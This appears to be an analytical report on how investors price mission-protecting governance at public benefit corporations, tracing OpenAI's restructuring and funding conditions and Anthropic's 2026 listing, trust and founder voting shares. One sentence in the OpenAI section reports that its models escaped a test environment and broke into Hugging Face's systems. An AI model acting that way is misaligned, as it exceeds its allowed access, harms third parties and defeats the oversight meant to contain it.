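PBC status probably matters most when someone offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter, whose directors would have breached their duties by turning down so high an offer, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have weighed that concern. Using the figures from the earlier golden-share example, if a PBC's directors would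 refuse one in ten offers that an ordinary board would accept, the expected loss is 1/3 × 30% × 1/10, or 1% of the share price.

### Venture funding

*The Future or Fancy?* (Dorff, Hicks and Solomon, 2021), the first large study of early investment in public benefit corporations (PBCs), found that the form was gaining acceptance. It concluded that investors believed PBCs could earn an acceptable return, though the legal status may have been only a secondary factor in venture capitalists' decisions. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon expected investment to stay in small, new companies for some years. Anthropic and OpenAI, both PBCs, have since reached a combined value of more than $1.8 trillion.

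Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, used Delaware's company register to compare PBCs with ordinary startups, a comparison group Dorff and colleagues didn't have. The register listed more than 6,000 PBCs by the end of 2024. Of the PBCs founded between 2013 and 2021, 11.2% raised venture capital within three years, compared with 5.6% of other startups.

The claim that PBCs are twice as likely to raise venture capital is too strong. It appears to count companies that became PBCs after they were founded, and nearly 80% of the venture-backed ones converted in the same quarter as their first venture investment or later, so their PBC status can't have led to that funding. When Chen and Mezzanotti excluded companies that converted, the gap shrank from 5.6 to 2.9 percentage points. That still makes PBCs about 50% more likely than the average startup to raise venture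 capital, and the gap held up when they compared companies in the same industry and state.

Venture investors can usually veto a change of legal form, so those who had already invested when a startup converted must have accepted the change. About 12% of conversions came in the same quarter as the first investment, roughly twice the rate in any nearby quarter, which suggests that investors sometimes made the change part of the deal. But the sample includes only startups that converted, so it leaves out any whose investors blocked the change.

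Much of the demand comes from investors who care about social goals. Venture firms were 13 percentage points more likely to back a PBC in a given year after raising a fund with such goals. When US states restricted the use of social criteria in investing public pension money, the PBC share of venture deals in those states fell by 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 1.2%. A social mission may therefore help a company raise money in some political climates and hinder it in others. Investors without a formal social mandate also seem willing to back PBCs, since leaving out deals with specialist social investors reduced the gap in funding only from 2.9 to 2.1 points.

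None of this measures the price investors paid. The average PBC deal raised $20.3 million, compared with $18.8 million for others, but investors can still discount a PBC by taking a larger stake for the same money. Paying $20 million for 20% of a company values it at $100 million, and paying the same for 25% values it at $80 million, a 20% discount with no change in deal size.

PBC deals were also 3.4 percentage points more likely to lead to a stock market listing, against an average of about 4% for all deals. A few popular companies with many investors could account for much of this large gap, because Chen and Mezzanotti counted each investor in each deal separately. They don't claim that PBC status caused the difference.

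Venture capital may also put pressure on a company's mission later. Aguirre (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Venture Capital*, cites Plum, a PBC that raised millions of dollars from ordinary and socially minded venture funds. Such funds generally have to sell their stakes within about ten years, and PBC status does little to control who buys them.

### Listed companies and the Veeva vote

Financial journalists often assume that stock market investors dislike PBCs. Ortutay writes that shareholders generally don't prefer the form because it gives more power to the board, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* warned in June 2026 that it "could cause some investors to discount the stock". There is little evidence either way. Few PBCs are listed, and those that predate the AI companies, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are comparatively small.

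With so few companies, a modest discount is nearly impossible to detect. If companies' valuations typically differ from those of their peers by 50%, the average for a group of 20 is uncertain by 50% / √20, or about 11%, so only a discount of about 22% or more could be distinguished from chance. Chen and Mezzanotti report that none of the venture-backed PBCs that went public dropped the status before or around their listing. This is some evidence against a large discount, because some companies would probably have given up the status if bankers had expected it to lower the price much.

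Veeva, which makes software for drug companies, offers the most direct test of investors' views, because it was already listed when it became a PBC in February 2021. Veeva (2021) reported that 99% of voting shareholders supported the change. Cooley (2021), a law firm, pointed out that Veeva had about 136 million shares with one vote each and 15 million with ten. The ten-vote shares therefore had about 52% of the votes, enough to pass the proposal by themselves.

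The 99% vote is still some evidence of what Veeva's other shareholders thought. Even if every vote against the change came from the one-vote shares, opponents would have held only about 2% of those shares, so few outside investors can have expected a serious loss. But they also knew that they probably couldn't stop the change, and that the company had already been run in much the same spirit.

Shareholders have been much less supportive when investors, rather than the company, proposed the conversion. Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations* covers 15 companies whose boards opposed such proposals. Most of the proposals got 1 to 3% of the votes, and the most successful, at the review site Yelp, got nearly 12%. Investors seem to have mostly followed the board in both cases, so the votes are better evidence of their trust in management than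 of the value they put on the legal form.

There seems to be no published estimate of how Veeva's share price reacted. A good estimate would be hard to make because Veeva had sent shareholders the proposal well before the meeting, and hardly anyone can have been surprised by the result. A 1% fall would also have been hard to distinguish from the share's ordinary daily movements.

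## OpenAI: what investors asked for in exchange for money

A non-profit has controlled OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since the company first took outside investors in 2019. Some later investors made their funding conditional on changes to that structure, and the amounts and deadlines became public. OpenAI therefore provides more direct evidence than the listed PBCs, whose investors never put a price on the legal form.

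### A ceiling on returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with no shareholders. Its charter, which Lévesque (2026) quotes in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, states that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". By 2019 it needed more money than donors would give, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take investments. The non-profit's board ran the subsidiary. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones. Anything above the caps belonged to the non-profit. The subsidiary's agreement warned investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

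Investors had accepted a limit on their profit and given up any say over who ran the company. The limit could cost them much more, for example if an investor paid 100 for a stake that would probably do badly but had a small chance of an enormous gain.

| What the stake becomes worth | Chance | Payout without a cap | Payout with a tenfold cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 50 | 50 |
| 300 | 30% | 300 | 300 |
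| 3,000 | 10% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Average | | 420 | 220 |

The cap removes 200 of the 420, nearly half. An investor who expected the non-profit's board to reduce the company's value by a tenth would lose only 42. The cap affects only the 3,000 row, but that row is the main reason investors are attracted to a company like OpenAI.

Caps also made investors' rights hard to compare, because two investors with equal stakes could have different claims on the same profits if they had bought in different years.

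### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. No investor, including Microsoft, had a seat on the board.

Some investors considered suing the directors, according to a Reuters report cited in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which former staff and safety advocates wrote. A lawsuit would have been difficult because the directors' duty was to the mission.

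The employees did more than the investors to reverse Altman's dismissal. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave, and Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of computing, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Investors learned that they had almost no legal power over the board, but also that the board could not enforce a decision that both the staff and Microsoft opposed.

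Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion when the board fired Sam Altman. The sale went ahead early in 2024 at more than $80 billion, so the crisis barely lowered the price. Buyers may have thought that the non-profit's control did little to reduce the value of their shares, or that the new directors would never try anything similar.

### Money with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. According to press reports at the time, the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert to a for-profit company within two years. Some reports said OpenAI also had to remove the cap on returns.

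A refund right can hide a governance discount. Suppose shares will be worth 100 if the company converts and 70 if it doesn't, and investors see a 25% chance that it won't. The shares are worth 92.5 on average. With a reliable refund they are worth 100, because investors get their money back if the conversion fails. On these figures, investors who invested at a $157 billion valuation with the refund would have accepted only about $145 billion without it, so OpenAI kept the higher valuation by taking on the risk of a failed conversion itself.

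In March 2025 the Japanese technology investor SoftBank agreed to lead a larger round, of $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, which Neowin's *OpenAI becomes a $852 billion giant with record-breaking $122B funding round* (2026) describes as a record for a private technology company at the time. SoftBank announced that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by 31 December 2025.

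The price per share was the same either way, so the penalty for delay was a smaller investment. If OpenAI had raised the other $20 billion from others at a valuation of $240 billion, it would have given up 8.3% of the company instead of 6.7%, a difference worth about $5 billion at the original valuation. The danger was greater if nobody else would invest that much.

In December 2024, OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, while the non-profit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The non-profit would have lost control of the business.

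### Regulators keep the non-profit in charge

A state attorney general can act on behalf of the people a charity is meant to benefit. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024, a week after OpenAI announced the $6.6 billion round. Her office says in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) that OpenAI dropped its first plan after prompting from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control but the profit caps would end.

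Management had its own reason to like this outcome, since a structure that protects a mission can also protect the people in charge, as dual-class shares can. In February 2025 Elon Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for the non-profit's assets. Not For Private Gain cites a Financial Times report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the non-profit, possibly to block a hostile takeover.

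Investors kept buying while the restructuring was uncertain. Fortune (2025) reported in August that the funding round was oversubscribed, though the restructuring still needed Microsoft's approval.

### The October 2025 recapitalization

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025, two months before SoftBank's deadline and almost a year before the refund right would have taken effect. The business became a PBC, and the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. Investors exchanged their capped interests for ordinary stock.

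The Foundation received 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of $500 billion. Employees had sold shares at the same valuation earlier that month, so buyers probably expected the deal to go through. Microsoft got 27%, with access to OpenAI's technology until 2032, according to a headline linked from Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That left 47% for employees and other investors.

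The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Its tax filing valued its shares at $140.2 billion and its rights to more at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted by Slashdot.

In return, the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. OpenAI has never published the caps in full, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair. Suppose the caps had added up to $2 trillion and the Foundation had been entitled to 2% of the profits below them, the share reported in 2023. Leaving aside the warrant, if OpenAI ended up worth $1 trillion, the Foundation would have $260 billion under the new terms, compared with $20 billion under the old ones. If OpenAI ended up worth $5 trillion, the Foundation would have $1.3 trillion instead of $3.04 trillion. On these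 assumptions, the new terms are better for the Foundation if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $2.65 trillion, and better for investors if it ends up worth more.

### What control the Foundation kept

The Foundation holds a separate security called Class N stock. Under the memorandum that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI, this stock gives the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the business, or create most kinds of new stock that can vote on directors.

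These powers don't depend on the Foundation's 26% stake. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and still control the board, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, written with Orson Aguilar for a coalition of critics. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, by contrast, must keep a controlling interest in its company. If OpenAI's foundation sold all its shares, it would have no financial reason to care about the share price and would resemble a trust more than an industrial foundation.

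Investors gained one power they had lacked in 2023. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation keeps its 26% stake and votes against a removal, 90% of the other shares would have to support it. If the Foundation sold its shares, two-thirds would be enough. The Foundation would choose the replacements in either case.

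The attorneys general attached other conditions. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights. It also had a year to add another director who would not serve on the company's board.

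Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* notes that the attorneys general reserved the right to go to court if a dispute arises. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court in 2002 to stop the Hershey sale.

### How the Foundation has used its power

Kolter testified in a May 2026 trial that the safety committee had twice formally asked for model delays, and that its requests for information had delayed other models. He said the committee met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). These delays must have cost the company something, but evidently not enough to discourage new investors.

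The same update criticizes the Foundation's wider oversight. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the safety committee had any staff of its own. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the non-profit "a grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part that ensures safety.

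In September the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano as its second director who isn't on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review by critics, points out that the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors serve on both boards. That is far more overlap than Hansmann and Thomsen found at the most profitable Danish companies.

### A listing put off until 2027

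On the day of the recapitalization, Altman said a stock market listing was "the most likely path", given how much capital OpenAI would need (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Quartz (2026) puts the company's planned spending on computing infrastructure at about $600 billion through 2030. Over five years, that averages about $120 billion a year, about five times OpenAI's annual revenue at its early 2026 rate of $2 billion a month.

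In its next large round, in March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Unlike the earlier conditions, which concerned the company's structure, this one concerns the ability to sell shares or the technology.

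| Round | Amount | Valuation | Condition | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Refund on request without a conversion in two years | OpenAI converted after about 13 months |
| March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | Could fall to $20 billion without a restructuring by the end of 2025 | SoftBank paid in full |
| March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | $35 billion waits for a listing or a technological milestone | OpenAI had not listed by early December 2026 |

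In May 2026 OpenAI won the trial at which Kolter and Taylor had testified. Musk, a co-founder, had sued to undo its conversion, but the jury found that he had filed too late, and the judge dismissed the case. In June OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the SEC, the US securities regulator, to list its shares. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reports that the company had not chosen a listing date and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

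Bracy's coalition asked the SEC to make OpenAI disclose what its structure could cost shareholders, and argued that the SEC should pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI did. It's unclear whether the Foundation's powers will stay the same after a listing. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that they will.

SoftBank's shares fell more than 12% in a day in late June on a report that OpenAI's listing would be delayed. SoftBank had promised OpenAI about $65 billion and had to repay a $40 billion loan by March 2027, so its shareholders had reason to worry about when it could sell its OpenAI shares. In September, Altman confirmed that OpenAI would wait until 2027, calling the present an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected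 to be ready to go public in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

Meanwhile OpenAI went back to private investors. They offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (2026). The two sides settled on $1.25 trillion in November, and OpenAI had raised $15 billion by the middle of the month, according to a CNBC report cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

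### Did investors object to the caps or to the control?

One interpretation is that investors punished the structure until OpenAI gave it up. They threatened to withdraw or withhold large sums, and OpenAI responded with a plan to end non-profit control. Even the compromise gave them more than the removal of the profit caps. According to Not For Private Gain, the non-profit used to control management, but apart from safety decisions it can now do little more than choose directors. The non-profit also lost its right to govern artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most work as well as people can). Microsoft had no rights to such technology under the old terms and now has some.

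The other interpretation is that investors mainly disliked capped returns and unclear rights, but would accept a non-profit that appoints the board. The caps were the costlier restriction in the earlier example, and OpenAI removed them permanently. It also planned to end the non-profit's control, but it withdrew that plan and investors still provided the money.

SoftBank paid in full after a restructuring that left the non-profit in charge, though it could have held back up to $20 billion if its contract had required an end to that control. This looks like the best evidence for this view, but SoftBank was buying at a $300 billion valuation while others were buying at $500 billion. Shares that cost it $22.5 billion were worth about $37.5 billion, and few investors would give up such a gain over a board's voting rules.

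The March 2026 round is more convincing evidence because its investors had no earlier agreement to protect. They knew about the Class N stock and valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, 46% more than five months earlier. Axios also treated the Foundation as a minor matter in its June preview of the AI listings. It called Anthropic's PBC status a bigger deal, although OpenAI is also a PBC.

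The view that investors mainly objected to the caps therefore fits the evidence better. But investors may have accepted the Foundation's control because they expected it to do little. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, its warrant is worth more if the share price rises, and in 2023 the board that fired Sam Altman reinstated him after most of the staff threatened to leave. Investors' acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a non-profit with an independent board and a history of overruling management.

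### The limits of one case

A governance discount is very hard to detect because OpenAI was raising record sums throughout. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, a 3% discount would be $37.5 billion, far less than the gap between what OpenAI asked for in September and what investors offered. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the final price was also below the $1.4 trillion first sought for the round. Some of that 11% shortfall could reflect the Foundation's control, but it could equally reflect competition, since an analyst quoted by O'Brien thought OpenAI was losing its early lead to Google and Anthropic.

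Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have been worth with ordinary governance, or how many investors considered its structure and declined to invest. The full contracts are also private, so the reported conditions may not include every protection that investors obtained.

Strong demand from investors also gave OpenAI unusual bargaining power, much like that of the founders whom Aggarwal and colleagues studied. A company with only one interested investor might have had to give up non-profit control as well as the caps. Because OpenAI had started as a charity, two attorneys general could also insist that the non-profit keep control. A founder who adds a mission-protecting structure to an ordinary company would usually have to defend it without their help.

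## Anthropic's stock market listing as a test

OpenAI put off its listing until 2027, but its closest rival, Anthropic, went ahead. Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in 2021. It priced its shares on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq exchange the next day. OpenAI's investors had bargained in private for refunds and deadlines, whereas Anthropic's new shareholders had to accept its structure or not buy, and their orders helped set a public price.

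### Five classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only Class A. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October. The "general vote" covers almost everything shareholders decide, apart from the directors the trust picks.

| Class | Held by | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
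| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
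| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The trust's share gives it four of the seven seats on the board. Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two of the other three and holders of preferred stock, mostly earlier investors, elected the third, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The founders' share now decides all three, so investors have lost the one seat reserved for them.

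The founders' majority is new. In August Anthropic was preparing to give its leaders extra votes for the first time, to protect them from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It then asked its shareholders to approve the plan. They had invested without knowing that they would lose most of their say, much like shareholders in the Belgian companies that adopted unequal votes after they were formed. But Anthropic's shareholders were also about to gain a public market for their shares.

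Class F stock protects control better than the usual ten-vote shares because it carries 50.1% of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic sells. Selling new shares doesn't reduce the trust's right to elect directors either. Anthropic has therefore avoided the limit that makes it hard for foundation-owned companies to raise money.

The founders' financial stake can shrink considerably. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the seven own about 9% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% in total. A founder could give away 98% and keep a say over the Class F share, so the seven might control the general vote with about 0.2% of the company.

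Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula shows why this might worry investors. For a private benefit of $100 million, controllers who own 9% of a company would accept a loss to the company of up to $1.1 billion, and controllers who own 2% would accept up to $5 billion. People who have promised most of their fortune to charity may not want many private benefits, though, so the formula is probably more useful for judging how large a loss they would accept for the mission.

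### What would end each power

The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, most of the remaining founders must agree on how to vote it. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. A tie on a yes-or-no question becomes possible if one founder leaves or abstains.

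Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report. Shareholders could then replace only about a third of the directors each year. This old defence against takeovers adds little while the trust still picks four of the seven directors. It would matter much more if the trust had also lost that power.

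The trust's share has no expiry date, but it is harder to tell who could take the trust's power away. Some reports before the listing said that 85% of shareholders could override it. Loops found no such rule in the charter in force in early October, which let the trust's share become an ordinary one only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. Loops presumes that the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published, lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

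If an 85% rule still applies and counts general votes, outside shareholders can't use it alone, because they have at most 49.9% of those votes. They would need the founders and about 70% of the Class A votes. But the prospectus seems to describe an easier way to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, concludes from a close reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can do it together. That would give Anthropic's employees a formal version of the power OpenAI's staff used in 2023 to bring back Sam Altman.

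If Mowshowitz is right, investors have less reason to fear a reckless trust, because founders and employees own a great deal of stock and would lose heavily if the trust's directors ruined the company. The same rule makes the trust a weaker protector of the mission, since it keeps its power only while at least one of the two groups it oversees supports it.

### A trust that picks directors

The trust has five seats, and four were filled at the time of the October filing. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one.

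The trust's formal powers are narrower than *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) suggests. That article, a Wall Street Journal report in a Swiss magazine, calls the trust opaque and able to stop company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic says in its prospectus that trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a model's release, trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them.

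The trust had the right to a majority on the board, but it had to fill its seats to have one. In early October one of its four seats was empty, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

On the day trading began, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked who at Anthropic "actually gets to say no" when the mission and commercial interests conflict. Formally, that power belongs to the four directors chosen by the trust, who must all agree to use it. Neither they nor the trustees have publicly said no on a matter that cost shareholders much money, so investors had no record from which to judge how often they would.

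### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic bluntly warned in its prospectus that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. It also asked buyers to try "not to think of your purchase in purely transactional terms" and said it would balance profits against the public good. OpenAI went further in 2019, when it warned its first investors to think of their money as a kind of donation, but it was then a small private company.

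Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, on its nominating committee. Investor groups normally oppose such arrangements, and this one has no obvious connection with the mission.

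Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has given roughly 5% of itself to a Public Benefit Fund that it set up. This is an easily measured cost of the mission, since the 846.8 million Class N shares were worth about $70 billion at the price the public paid. Buyers could see the gift in the share count, and it is probably larger than any loss they expected from the trust's decisions.

Mowshowitz complains that the filing makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. He thinks it plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz says the filing makes clear that Anthropic won't do so alone. Investors who believed that would expect the mission to cost them little.

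### How much the structure could be expected to cost

A controller can lower a company's value by refusing a takeover. A merger with Anthropic would need approval from both the board, where the trust picks the majority, and the general vote, which the founders control. In the golden-share example, a holder who refused half of all offers cost shareholders about 5% of the share price, assuming a one-in-three chance of an offer. Hardly anyone could afford Anthropic, which would cost $1.95 trillion at a 30% premium on $1.5 trillion. If the chance of such an offer is one in a hundred and the founders and trust would always refuse, the expected loss is 0.3% of the share price.

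The trust's directors could also hold back a product. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If one model brought in half of that and the directors withdrew it for three months, the lost revenue would be $8.5 billion, or about 0.6% of the company's value.

A delay could cost far more if customers moved to a rival permanently. Anthropic plans to use AI to speed up its own research and, according to Mowshowitz's summary, warned in the filing that it will lose to its competitors if this fails. If there is a 5% chance that the trust's directors will one day order a halt that destroys 30% of the company's value, the expected loss is 1.5%. A discount of that size would be undetectable in the share price, which moved by far more than that on its first day.

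### The price

Anthropic first planned to sell 801.4 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, and the founders offered another 23.6 million. By the Sunday before pricing, orders had reached close to seven times the number of shares on offer (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). The company then raised the price to $83 and the offer from 825 million shares to 980 million, or about $81 billion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The banks that ran the sale used their option to buy more, which brought the public offering to 1,127 million shares and $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

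Seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought another 313 million shares in a private sale at the same price, for about $26 billion. They received Class N shares, which have no general vote.

| Date | Price per share | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026, private funding round | | $965 billion |
| November, planned range | $70–78 | about $1.3–1.4 trillion |
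| 18 November, offer price | $83 | about $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | just over $2 trillion |
| 19 November, close | just over $97 | about $1.75 trillion |

Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the $83 offer price (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and closed 17% above it (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), on a day when US stock indexes fell to their lowest in seven months. The jump is underpricing, not evidence about a governance discount, because investors who bought at $83 and those who paid more a few hours later all knew about the trust and the founders' votes.

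Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of about $2 trillion, according to a Financial Times report that Dina cites. The founders' extra votes became public in August, and the offer valued Anthropic a quarter below that expectation. The gap could be read as a penalty, but the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the exchange, had also lost 13% since early October, and Anthropic's growth had slowed. When its third-quarter revenue became known, at about the time of the October filing, prediction markets lowered their valuation of the company by about 4%. Mowshowitz thinks the fall would have been larger if people had not already known that its models had gone through a difficult period.

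The rise since May is also weak evidence that investors liked the structure. The $965 billion valuation came before the founders had extra votes, and at the offer price the company was worth over 50% more. However, revenue grew by about 45% in the third quarter alone, which could explain most of the increase whatever investors thought of the voting rules.

### What investors objected to

The investors who publicly turned the shares down mostly complained about the price. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Newsweek that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes". Ken Fisher, the founder of Fisher Investments, said buyers can often find a better moment long after a company lists. The Associated Press's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) lists other worries, including volatile markets, tougher regulation under a Democratic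 Congress and the public's growing dislike of AI. It says the governance structure gives investors less control, but doesn't include this among those worries.

Governance had looked like a bigger question before the filing. PitchBook (2026), which sells data on private investments, gave Anthropic a governance score of 8.0 and said the filing might lower it to as little as 5.5 or raise it to as much as 8.5, the widest range of any factor it scored. The open questions included whether the Amodeis would get founder control and whether the trust would keep its status. Both happened, and the shares still sold above their planned range.

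Some large investors may have stayed away because of the voting rules without saying so, but their absence would have made little difference. Orders for seven times 825 million shares come to nearly 5.8 billion, and a fifth of them would have covered every share that the public eventually bought. Real demand was probably lower, because investors often order more than they want when they expect to receive only part of it. Even so, demand was high enough for the shares to sell without a good many objectors.

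### SpaceX as a comparison

SpaceX, which listed in June with Elon Musk in control, is the closest available comparison. The figures for its ownership and votes come from Adams and Ferreira.

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Raised from the public | $86.2 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Value at the offer price | $1.77 trillion | about $1.5 trillion |
| Founders' share of the company | about 42% | about 9% |
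| Founders' share of general votes | more than 80% | at least 50.1% |
| Who picks most directors | Elon Musk | The trust |

Within six months, public investors paid about $180 billion for shares in the two companies, even though those shares can't outvote the founders. This is good evidence that investors will finance companies they can't control, but very weak evidence about how founder control affects share price. SpaceX's higher valuation has many possible explanations, because it launches rockets and runs a satellite network as well as an AI business.

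Musk bears about 42% of any loss he causes, while Anthropic's founders bear about 9%, so in theory investors should worry more about careless decisions at Anthropic. But the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust can dismiss its chief executive, while nobody can dismiss Musk against his will. Anthropic's arrangement is close to the one that Burkart and Lee's model favours, in which managers own shares and someone else can remove them, though it works only if the founders and employees don't overrule the trust.

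A proper test would need a similar company without a controller, and there isn't one among the leading AI developers. Google and Meta also have founders with most of the votes, and a foundation appoints OpenAI's board. If investors mark down all of these companies for how they are controlled, comparing them won't reveal the discount.

### Reading the demand

The founders' extra votes make it hard to isolate the trust's effect on Anthropic's share price. Had Anthropic listed with the trust and ordinary voting for everything else, the price would have shown how investors value a company whose directors mostly answer to people with no financial stake. Instead, buyers got the trust along with a familiar kind of founder control. The price may therefore reflect both investors who liked the founders' votes because they make it easier to overrule the trust and investors who liked the trust because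 it can check the founders.

Buyers also had reasons to ignore Anthropic's governance structure. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. Small investors rarely vote, so they lose little when their votes can't decide anything.

The seven technology companies are in a different position because several of them sell chips or computing power to Anthropic. For example, a chip maker might invest $1 billion and expect Anthropic to spend an extra $1 billion on its products, at a 40% profit margin. It would then break even if its shares were worth only $600 million, so it could tolerate a large governance discount. But the suppliers paid the same price as the public, so their eagerness didn't set that price directly. They helped mainly by providing more than a fifth of the money,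 which left fewer shares for other investors to buy.

In the private sale, the suppliers paid $83 for non-voting Class N shares, the same price the public paid for voting Class A shares. That makes sense, since Class A holders can't outvote the founders. Class N shares also generally convert to Class A when their holders sell them to an outsider, so the suppliers gave up very little.

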